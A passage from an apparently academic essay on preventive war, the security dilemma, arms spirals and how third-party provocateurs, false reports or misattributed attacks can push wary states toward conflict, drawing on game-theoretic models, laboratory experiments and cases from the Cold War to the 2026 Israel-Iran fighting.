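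Politicians have a further reason to wait. They would take the blame for a war fought now, whereas a later decline would be their successors' problem. But loss aversion, which Jervis stressed, can make leaders more willing to gamble on war. Levy does not claim to know which tendency is stronger. It probably depends on the leader, so it is hard for outsiders to predict how a leader will react to a reported decline.

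Statistical evidence broadly supports the theory. Leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, but datasets record the power it had, so Bell and Johnson built a model to forecast each state's future power in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They found that a state is more likely to become the target of a war when its expected future chance of winning rises. This finding covers shifts that observers could foresee from real trends, not invented breakthroughs. Levy also warns that the usual indices of armies, economies and populations miss sudden jumps such as an arms sale or a new weapon, which are the shifts that a falsehood would most likely imitate.

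Laboratory experiments can control what participants expect. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had students play a game based on Fearon's model for real money. One player proposed a division of a resource worth 1 per round. The other accepted it or chose a lottery that cost each of them 0.2 and gave the winner the resource for the rest of the game. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards. The probability that the game continued after each round was 0.3 in some sessions and 0.7 in others.

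In this game, a longer future should make responders more likely to fight, because they have more rounds of weakness to fear. Most research on cooperation, by contrast, suggests that people behave better when they expect to meet again. The theory implies that every responder should reject the first offer when the future is long and that none should when it is short. After some practice, responders rejected 63% of first offers with the long future and 51% with the short one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Among offers of at least half the resource, they rejected 61% and 45%, a significant difference.

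The effect was in the predicted direction but far smaller than predicted, partly because proposers offered too little. With the short future, they needed to offer 0.73 to make acceptance worthwhile but offered 0.63 on average, so many rejections were sensible. Fear of future weakness evidently matters to people with no armies or voters to think about, but an observer who knew every number in the game would still have predicted individual choices badly.

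### Two false gaps and a false arsenal

The Cold War provides two tests of what can happen when a state overestimates a rival's growing strength. In the mid-1950s American intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years, and Soviet air displays encouraged that belief. U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the country in 1956, found far fewer. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, many Americans came to believe in a missile gap. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

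In both cases the supposed shift was large and near, and the United States responded by building more bombers and missiles rather than attacking. President Eisenhower's government had already rejected preventive war as a policy in 1954, and a war with a nuclear-armed state would have been ruinous even if the United States had won. Arming required a much smaller sacrifice. In the two-period example, a state that could keep its future chance of winning at 0.3 by spending less than 0.1 on weapons would rather do so than fight.

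The 2003 Iraq war comes closer to a war over an invented shift in power. George W. Bush's administration argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and American leaders expected a quick victory, so preventive war seemed to carry little risk. Debs and Monteiro use the war as their main illustration. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had chemical or biological weapons, which gave him a motive for the kind of secrecy that makes suspicion dangerous.

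The case is weaker evidence for the power of a planted lie than it first seems. The reports included forged documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later anyway. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as their main rationale for the war, which leaves open how far they acted on that fear themselves. If they wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, the false reports mattered mostly because they won over the public and Congress. Either way, the government was already looking for evidence of this kind.

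### Israel, Iran and the limits of prevention

Israel has repeatedly used force against nuclear programmes. It bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and neither attack led to a war. Iran was a harder target, and when Levy wrote in 2011 Israeli leaders were still debating what to do about it. They attacked in June 2025. An attack had become less risky by then because Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences in 2024. Israel argued that Iran was close to a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. Iran did have an enrichment programme, and the dispute was over what it meant to do with it and how soon.

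The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But another war broke out on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The Irish Times' *Israel and Iran end latest outbreak of fighting* (2026) reported that Israel and Iran traded strikes again in June and stopped after President Trump intervened. A memorandum between the United States and Iran followed, but in August Iran's president was still defending it as the best way out of what PBS News' *Iran's president says U.S. memorandum is best path out of stalled war* (2026) called a stalled war. Late in the year the United States was maintaining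 a blockade and considering further strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*.

The strikes also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspection, Reuters reported. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the strikes reduced what Iran could build in the short run but made it harder to detect what it builds next. A false report about a hidden site would now be more dangerous than before 2025, because no inspector could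 quickly disprove it.

### A race for advanced AI

Some writers expect the same fear to arise over artificial intelligence, because they think the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could gain a decisive military lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage the leading project to prevent this, by cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary. The three writers think this prospect could deter any state from bidding for dominance, and they call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction.

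In Debs and Monteiro's model, deterrence of this kind works when arming is visible. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre but not a better training method, and outsiders may be unable to tell how capable a rival's unreleased system is. A government might therefore strike a project that was nowhere near a breakthrough, or fail to notice one that was close. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend more transparency and AI-assisted inspections.

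It is also uncertain how much an attack would achieve. Destroying a data centre would slow a rival, but copies of a trained model may survive elsewhere, and the rival's researchers would still know how to build another. An attack would look more attractive if leaders believed that a lead of a few months would become permanent. If they expected the rival to recover soon, they would have the same reason to hold back as a government considering a strike on a nuclear programme that its enemy could quickly rebuild.

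## The security dilemma and arms spirals

A preventive war requires one state to be overtaking another. But two equally strong states that want only to keep what they have can also come to fear each other because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that states, unlike householders who bar their windows, often threaten others by protecting themselves. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey overlooked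 the threat that the British navy posed to Germany's trade and colonies.

In a spiral, each state's defensive arming frightens the other into arming too, and each then takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility. Without that inference, there could still be an arms race, but it would not make either side think worse of the other.

Governments may not even consider mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

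### How much suspicion is enough

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) presents a simple version of the problem. Two states simultaneously choose between restraint and a hawkish act. A normal state gets 1 if both show restraint and 0 if both are hawkish. If only one is hawkish, it gets g and the other loses l. Because g is less than 1, a normal state prefers peace to taking advantage of its rival. But it believes there is a probability μ that its rival is a hostile type, which is always hawkish.

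If normal rivals show restraint, restraint is worth (1 − μ) − μl to a normal state and a hawkish act is worth (1 − μ)g. Restraint is the better choice as long as

μ ≤ (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, a state can tolerate suspicion of up to one third. If the loss from being caught off guard, l, is 3 instead of 1, the limit falls to one seventh. Peace requires both states to be under the limit. If A's suspicion of B exceeds it, A will be hawkish, and if B knows this, B will be hawkish too, even if it has little suspicion of A.

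The limit is higher if one state moves first and the other can see that move before it responds. If the rival misreads one peaceful act in ten as hawkish, then with the original numbers the first mover will still show restraint when its suspicion is as high as 44%, because a hawkish act would certainly bring a hawkish reply and restraint usually would not. Jervis similarly argues that states that are hard to conquer can wait to see what a rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

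### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's offensive spending with 50 cents of its own, each reaction will be smaller than the one before and the race will die down. If it needs $1.50, each reaction will be larger. When attack has the advantage, waiting is also dangerous in a crisis, because the side that moves first may win quickly.

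Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the real balance between them. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short, decisive war, so their armies rushed to attack, although trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Their navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in port. In 1939 Britain and France believed so firmly in defence that they never seriously considered attacking Germany while its army was busy in Poland. That belief had made them less threatening to Germany, but it also gave Hitler more freedom.

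The other variable is whether a state's defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot invade anyone, so a state that relied on them could protect itself without frightening its neighbours. If it began to buy heavy tanks and mobile artillery, its neighbours would have some warning that it might attack. In practice the distinction often depends on the situation. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected new forts on Germany's western border to keep France out and so weaken French influence in Central Europe. Navies are especially hard to classify.

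The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive from defensive forces. It almost disappears when defence has the advantage and states can tell them apart. Jervis thinks nuclear weapons have much the same effect as an advantage for defence, because an attacker cannot escape retaliation and neither side has to match every increase in the other's arsenal.

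Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, doubts that wars are more common when attack has the advantage. He judges the balance by how wars between roughly equal opponents went, taking long contests of attrition as a sign that defence was stronger and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that attack was. By this test, defence was stronger in Europe from 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent and costly, and attack was stronger from 1815 to 1914, when wars were rarer. He attributes this pattern to the danger rulers face when attack is stronger, since they may lose the capital and their throne. When defence is stronger, they can fight over border provinces with little risk to themselves.

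Fearon grants that two facts support Jervis. States that share a border have fought far more often than states that do not, and the major powers have been at peace with one another since nuclear weapons appeared. Fearon's own evidence compares long periods that differed in many other ways, and it measures how wars turned out, whereas a spiral depends on what leaders expect. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a technology favouring attack will make war more likely.

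### Doubt about what the rival believes

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that even unbiased leaders can take the last step of a spiral and treat a frightened rival's weapons as proof of hostility. In his model, a state does not know whether its rival is greedy or wants only security, or whether a security-seeking rival trusts or fears it. In the spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build weapons, and trusting security seekers do not.

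Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is greedy, a 40% chance that B is fearful and a 40% chance that B is trusting. If B builds arms, A can rule out only that B is trusting, so A's estimate of the probability that B is greedy rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. A's reasoning is correct even if B is in fact fearful.

This could not happen if A knew how B saw it. If all security seekers in B's position were afraid, they would all build, and A would learn nothing from seeing B do so. If they all trusted A, none would build, and only a greedy B would alarm A. A spiral between two security seekers therefore requires each to be unsure whether the other knows its motives. Leaders who assume that everyone knows they are peaceful, like those Jervis described, react even more strongly. They rule out the possibility that B is afraid, so in this example, seeing B build would raise their suspicion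 that B is greedy from 20% to certainty.

A spiral need not end in war. In Kydd's model, two security seekers risk fighting only if striking first brings an advantage. Otherwise they remain armed and suspicious.

### Can restraint reassure?

If building weapons raises suspicion, holding back should lower it. Charles Glaser, a political scientist, has argued that a state can show good intentions by cutting its forces, passing up an easy conquest or choosing defensive weapons. An expansionist state would give up much more by doing this than a peaceful one would. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains that offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, reject this argument. They believe that if restraint is safe enough for a peaceful state to try, an aggressor can fake it without giving up much.

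Kydd replied in later work that there are always concessions risky enough to put off an aggressor but not a peaceful state. Both kinds of state lose if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the aggressor also gives up the chance to exploit the rival. Words alone are not enough to reassure a rival. When Kaiser Wilhelm II told the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against Japan, he only made relations with Britain worse.

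Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game in random pairs. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting a partner who cooperated, $0.33 if neither cooperated, and nothing if exploited. For hostile players, the first two amounts were swapped. The first round had the same payoffs, multiplied by a factor of 0.2 to 2.

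Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign. If the two rounds are worth the same, cooperating in the first costs a benign player 11 cents on average and a hostile player 33 cents. It also earns either type an average of 22 cents in the second round, because a benign partner will then trust them. Benign players should therefore cooperate if the first round is worth up to twice as much as the second, and hostile players only if it is worth up to two thirds as much, so a player who cooperates when its value is between those limits must be benign.

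The players behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but much less consistently. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate. In 14 of the 18 versions of the game, these pairs should always have cooperated in the second round, but even in the best version they did so only 54% of the time. When trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Some players were so pessimistic that they earned less than they could have. In one version with high trust, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average, while refusing was worth 65.

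Experienced officials might do better than students, or they might do worse because they have more to lose. Still, the experiment suggests that reassurance is possible but unreliable, and that it works least well between the rivals who need it most.

### When a reassuring act looks like a threat

Each player in that experiment could see exactly what the other had done, which governments often cannot. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to attack. This is a single episode from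 an exercise, and Swaine uses it to argue for more reassurance between the two countries. But it fits Jervis's second variable well, since a carrier's position rarely shows whether its owner means to attack.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found that people in both countries reasoned in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view helped less than scholars had hoped, and could backfire when respondents felt that the other country threatened their own country's identity or goals.

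A single misreading can do more harm when misreadings are rare. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is hostile, then sees an act that looks hawkish. Its estimate rises to 53% if it expects to misread one peaceful act in ten, and to 92% if it expects to misread only one in a hundred.

When a state misreads a rival's peaceful act as hostile, the outcome depends on whether the rival knows about the misreading. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if it does, it can understand the hostile response and keep showing restraint until the other side reads its act correctly, so two normal states eventually settle into peace. If it does not know, it may see the response as unprovoked and reply in kind, and the two can remain in conflict permanently. Kydd had concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information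 improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that better information can make spirals rarer but longer, because each misreading is then more convincing. Their model assumes that states care only about the present and never misread a hostile act as peaceful, so it shows that lasting spirals are possible but not how common they are.

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) model private reassurance between rivals. They find that costly private messages make conflict less likely to start but do not shorten it once it has begun. If such messages sometimes leak, news of a successful one can lead to permanent peace, and news of a failed one to permanent distrust.

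### Do arms races lead to war?

Early statistical evidence seemed to show a strong link between arms races and war. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race, and only 3 of the other 71. But Wallace had counted many pairs of states that fought in the two world wars as separate cases. Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, combined such cases and measured arms races differently. He found that when both states were building up their forces, only about a quarter of disputes led to war, and that most of the wars had no such build-up before them. Even a strong correlation would not prove that arms races cause war, because states also arm when they expect to fight.

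Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for worldwide trends and recent fighting. Higher military spending was not associated with more conflict in the short run. A 12% increase, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries often spend more when they expect trouble, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so these findings count against the idea that arming usually provokes war.

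The study is less useful as a test of the spiral model. Its definition of conflict requires only 25 battle deaths a year, most of the cases are civil wars, and spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states in the main analysis. The analysis of pairs of countries included only 61 conflicts. An 11% rise in a pair's joint spending went with a 5.3% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, but only when the measure included indirect conflict, such as support for each other's enemies. There was no significant effect on direct fighting. Averages like these could easily hide a dangerous spiral between a few hostile pairs. Autocracies were an exception to the general pattern, with a 12% increase in spending going with a 0.84% higher risk of conflict.

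### How far an outsider could push

Two states that already suspect each other might need little encouragement to begin a spiral. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio. The nationalist programmes were meant for listeners in Serbia, but residents of these villages voted more for extreme nationalist parties and painted more anti-Serb graffiti. Votes and graffiti are much less serious than war, however, and a government has to see a threat worth fighting over before it acts on such hostility.

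Ships and missiles also take years to build, and rivals watch each other's budgets and shipyards closely. This gives both governments many chances to offer concessions that require real sacrifice or to discover that they misread an earlier act. An outsider might conceal its part in the first alarm, but the spiral would depend on dozens of later decisions by ministers, generals and parliaments that the outsider could not control.

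Even an arms spiral that nobody stops may lead only to a costly peace. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and went through several serious crises without going to war with each other. Slantchev's argument about costly peace implies that the burden of arming can make war look less bad by comparison. But an instigator would have to wait years for that burden to build up and could not rely on either state to choose war over paying for its army.

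## How an outsider's provocation can work between two wary states

An arms spiral takes years to build, but mutual fear can also sway a single decision, such as whether to send troops to a border. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström ask how a third party could exploit that fear using only a public message. Their leading example is the September 2000 visit by Ariel Sharon, then leader of the Israeli opposition, to the Temple Mount, a Jerusalem site sacred to Jews and Muslims. The visit helped set off the second Palestinian uprising and derailed the peace talks.

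### How fear spreads between two leaders

As in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, the leaders of states A and B simultaneously choose a hawkish or a dovish act. The hawkish act could be an attack, but it could also be buying weapons, sending soldiers to disputed land or taking a tough line in negotiations. It costs a leader c, and only that leader knows how large c is. A leader who is the only hawk gains µ, and a dovish leader who faces a hawk loses d. With µ = 1 and d = 3, a leader's payoffs are:

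| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is hawkish | −c | 1 − c |
| Leader is dovish | −3 | 0 |

A leader with c below 1 is a committed hawk, who does better being hawkish whatever the rival does. One with c above 3 is a committed dove. Leaders in between are moderates, who want peace with a peaceful rival but would rather be hawkish than face a hawk unprepared. Because d is larger than µ, the leaders' actions are strategic complements, meaning that a rival's aggression makes a leader's own aggression more attractive. If µ were larger than d, they would be strategic substitutes, with the opposite effect.

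*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) simplifies the model by assuming that leaders' costs of being hawkish are spread evenly. If the cost c ranges from 0 to 5, one leader in five has a cost below 1 and is a committed hawk. A leader who expects a hawkish rival with probability p will be hawkish if c is below 1 + 2p. The 20% risk of meeting a committed hawk therefore makes moderates with costs of up to 1.4 hawkish. That raises the risk to 28%, which makes moderates with costs of up to 1.56 hawkish, and so on. The process settles at a cost of 1.67, where a third of leaders are hawkish. If no leader's cost were above 3, there would be no committed doves, and fear would make every leader hawkish.

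### When the extremist speaks

Now an extremist with ties to country A enters the game. This extremist knows the cost of A's leader but not that of B's, and wants A's leader to be hawkish and B's to be dovish. Everyone knows these preferences. Baliga and Sjöström call such a person a provocateur.

If A's leader would be hawkish anyway, a provocation would only put B on guard. If A's leader is so dovish that no threat would change that, a provocation would leave A exposed to an alarmed enemy. So the provocateur provokes B only when B's alarm would turn A's leader from dovish to hawkish. In the example, these are leaders with costs between 1.70 and 2.2, about one in ten.

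B therefore has reason to take the message seriously even though it is cheap talk. B can infer from it that A's leader is one of these wavering moderates and is about to become hawkish. B responds with a hawkish act unless its own leader is a committed dove. A's leader learns nothing new about A from the message, but turns hawkish because B will probably do so.

| | Chance that A is hawkish | Chance that B is hawkish |
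|---|---|---|
| No provocateur exists | 33% | 33% |
| Provocateur stays silent | 38% | 35% |
| Provocateur speaks | 100% | 60% |

If A's leader has a cost of 2 and B's a cost of 2.5, both would have been dovish without the provocateur. After the message, A's leader expects to lose 1.8 on average by staying dovish and 1.6 by being hawkish. B's leader, now certain of facing a hawk, would lose 3 by staying dovish and 2.5 by being hawkish. Both therefore choose to be hawkish and lose 2 and 2.5, when they would have lost nothing if both had stayed dovish.

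The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not a wavering moderate and is therefore more likely to be a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this silence to that of the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story, which did not bark because it knew the intruder. When both speech and silence are counted, the provocateur's presence raises the chance that both leaders are hawkish from 11% to 18% and lowers the chance that both are dovish from 44% to 36%. Every type of leader in either country would be better off without the provocateur, including the hawks in A who share the provocateur's aims.

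Adding a second provocateur, in country B, can make things worse or better. In this example, it further lowers the chance that both leaders are dovish, to 33%. If costs were distributed differently, it could raise that chance, because the second provocateur's silence can reassure A that B's leader is not about to turn hawkish.

### Why the leaders do not simply ignore it

David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism succeeds only if its targets respond as the terrorists want, and that the targets can always refuse. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither leader can safely refuse alone, because each expects the other to respond. Both would do better if they refused together, but a proposal to stay calm is itself cheap talk, and a leader planning a hawkish act would make the same proposal.

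The model also has an equilibrium in which both leaders ignore the message because each expects the other to ignore it. The model therefore shows that provocation can work, but not how often it will. Domestic politics may decide whether it does, because the equilibrium in which both leaders ignore the message disappears if looking tough after a provocation earns B's leader enough popularity. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the hostage crisis in Iran.

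The provocateur also needs to know A's leader well. Sharon knew Israeli politics from the inside, but someone with less knowledge might alarm B without making A more hawkish, which is the outcome a provocateur likes least. Provoking without that knowledge is more attractive when tension is already high, because B is then likely to be hawkish anyway and the provocateur has more to gain from making A hawkish too. An outsider who is unsure of A's leader is therefore least likely to benefit when the two countries are fairly calm.

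### A sender who wants war whatever the facts

The player who represents Sharon in the model wants A to be aggressive and B to give way. An instigator who wanted the two to fight would want both to be aggressive, and so would send the alarming message whatever A's leader was like. B would then learn nothing from the message, as with the announcements in Fearon's model, and would have no reason to respond. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove a similar result for costless private messages. On this logic, an instigator would have to hide its purpose or speak through someone whose interests made the message informative.

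People may be less careful than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, a third player with private information sent a public message to two players in a conflict game. The senders did not use their messages strategically. Hawkish messages still made the players more hawkish, and dovish messages made them less so, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the message served as a focal point, an obvious cue to what the other player would do. Governments have more time and staff than laboratory players to ask who is speaking and why, but this result is a reason not to assume that a provocation will be harmless because the provocateur's bad motives are known.

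### When aggression makes a rival back down

A provocateur loses this power when the acts are strategic substitutes. With the two numbers in the payoff table swapped (µ = 3 and d = 1), a leader with a cost of 2 will be hawkish against a dove but back down from a hawk. A message that made B more hawkish would make this leader more dovish, so a provocateur would never send it.

A pacifist could send the signal instead. Baliga and Sjöström imagine a peace rally in A which shows that A's leader is about to back down. B becomes more hawkish in response, and A's leader then backs down. They compare this to Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which favoured giving up nuclear weapons even at the risk of communist domination. Such a rally makes one side more peaceful and the other more aggressive, so its overall effect on peace is unclear.

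A related difficulty arises once fighting has begun. Szydlowski's *Fomenting conflict* (2024) models a sender who wants two parties to keep fighting a war of attrition. News that encourages one party to continue discourages the other, so the sender may end the conflict early by mistake.

It is hard to know which pattern a real dispute follows. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models a dispute in which either side may try to seize more territory. The acts are complements if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. When conflict would be ruinous, a leader who expects the rival to advance would rather give up the land. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) gives a threshold for equal rivals who each hold half the territory. Suppose each state values land by the square root of its share, so that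 half the territory is worth 0.71 of the whole. The acts are then substitutes whenever the damage from conflict to each side exceeds about a fifth of the value of the whole territory.

By this reasoning, the Cold War was mostly a contest of nerve. Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 apparently because he expected the United States to back down rather than risk a major war. But the result assumes that a state can always avoid war by conceding. If states fear a surprise attack that would leave them no chance to concede, their actions can be strategic complements even when war would be very destructive.

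The two sides of a dispute may also react differently to violence. Baliga and Sjöström cite studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence either had no effect or possibly deterred the Palestinians. In their model, provocation can still work when there is a little doubt about how B will react. But suppose B might gain 4 instead of 1 from being the only hawk, which would make it tend to back down from a hawkish A. If the chance that B has this higher gain exceeds two thirds, the provocation in the original example cannot work. Such doubt can be considerable, as it was during the Cold War, when American officials argued throughout about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union retreat or escalate.

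A provocation can even keep its targets from acting. In *Bargaining and War* (2020; later version 2024), Park and Campbell study two states deciding whether to force a neighbouring leader, the extremist, to give up dangerous weapons. The state more threatened by the weapons is more likely to act. If both states are moderates that prefer to act together, a provocative message from the extremist makes it less likely that both will act.

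### Provoking an enemy to win support at home

In *Collusion Among Adversaries* (2025), Malis asks why a leader would provoke an enemy into moving first, and why the enemy would do so. In his model, the leader wants support for a war from a domestic audience or an ally, who will give it only if war looks unavoidable. The leader privately threatens the enemy, who cannot tell whether the leader would attack without that support.

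Suppose 60% of leaders in this position would rather keep the peace, 20% would fight only with support, and 20% would fight with or without it. Only leaders in the last two groups send threats, so after a threat the enemy puts the chance that the leader will attack even without support at 50%, up from 20%. A moderately hostile enemy may then mobilise, because preparation makes war less damaging for it. It knows that mobilising will win the leader the missing support. Malis calls this collusion because the enemy gets to prepare and the leader gets the backing, while the audience, which would have preferred peace, ends up worse off.

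Malis applies the model to the Franco-Prussian War. In 1870 Bismarck wanted the smaller German states to unite under Prussia, and needed France to look like the aggressor. He published the Ems Dispatch, an edited report of a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador. France took it as an insult and declared war. Malis adds that France had its own reason to fight at once, since power was shifting towards Prussia. The dispatch therefore provoked a government that already had a commitment problem.

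Another of his cases is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, where North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer after covert raids and provocative patrols. Congress then authorised President Johnson to use force, which made later escalation politically easier.

The method failed in South Korea in 2024. According to Malis, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government flew drones that dropped leaflets over North Korea, hoping to provoke a reaction that would help it overcome political deadlock at home. Kim Jong Un did not mobilise. When Yoon declared martial law that December, the public saw no outside threat and overwhelmingly rejected the move. Malis also shows that a leader who can provoke an enemy with words can reassure one too, and that communication makes peace more likely overall if all types of leader are equally common. His mechanism depends on a threat from someone who commands an army,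 so an outsider could use it only by influencing or impersonating such a leader.

### Sabotaging peace talks

Extremists who cannot persuade others to go to war may still destroy the trust that a settlement depends on. Kydd and Walter (2002) argue in *Sabotaging the Peace* that extremists use violence during negotiations to exploit the moderates' uncertainty about each other. After an attack, a government has to judge whether its negotiating partner was unable or unwilling to stop the extremists.

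An outsider's attack most damages a government's trust in its partner when the partner seemed well able to prevent it. A government might, for example, be 60% sure of its partner's good faith. If a sincere partner would have prevented four attacks in five, and an insincere one only one in five, a single attack lowers that figure to 27%. If the partner is so weak that even in good faith it would have prevented only three attacks in ten, the figure falls only to 57%.

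Baliga and Sjöström interpret such attacks differently. In their model, Hamas's attacks during the Oslo peace process in the 1990s would signal that the Palestinian Authority's leaders were moderates who wanted peace, since Hamas would have had no need to provoke a conflict if those leaders were already hawks. A government could reasonably draw either conclusion from the same bombing, so outsiders would find it hard to predict which. Deadly attacks can also fail to derail a peace agreement. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, a bomb in Omagh killed 29 people in the deadliest single attack of the conflict in Northern Ireland, and the agreement survived.

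### When nobody is sure who did it

Baliga and Sjöström assume in their model that everyone knows who sent the message, but they think provocateurs gain extra power when a rival cannot tell their acts from those of a country's leaders. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky examine this kind of doubt in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2019, final version 2020), mainly with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, a defender sees an imperfect sign of who attacked, and it gains from punishing the culprit but loses from punishing anyone else.

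A defender with two equally likely suspects might be willing to retaliate against any state that is at least 40% likely to be guilty. Both suspects then have reason to hold back. If one becomes twice as aggressive as the other, suspicion after an attack shifts to 67% and 33%. The less suspected state is now below the 40% threshold, so it no longer has to fear retaliation and becomes more willing to attack.

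Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to imitate a state that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. American officials said that Russian military intelligence tried to pass as North Korea at the 2018 Winter Olympics by routing a cyberattack through North Korean internet addresses. In 1998 American investigators initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers. The culprits were two sixteen-year-olds in California and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

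Doubt about the culprit can protect an innocent suspect as well as a guilty one. A defender that knows it may be mistaken is reluctant to retaliate against anyone, so an instigator trying to start a war by shifting the blame would have to make the defender confident that the wrong suspect is guilty. For the same reason, better detection can weaken deterrence if it reveals more attacks without showing who carried them out.

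### The Mumbai attack of 2008

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, began a three-day attack on Mumbai that killed 166 people. Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, wanted better relations with India at the time. Baliga and Sjöström believe that militants sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, deliberately inflame the conflict, partly because doing so relieves pressure on extremists the ISI supports. Pakistan denied that the state was involved.

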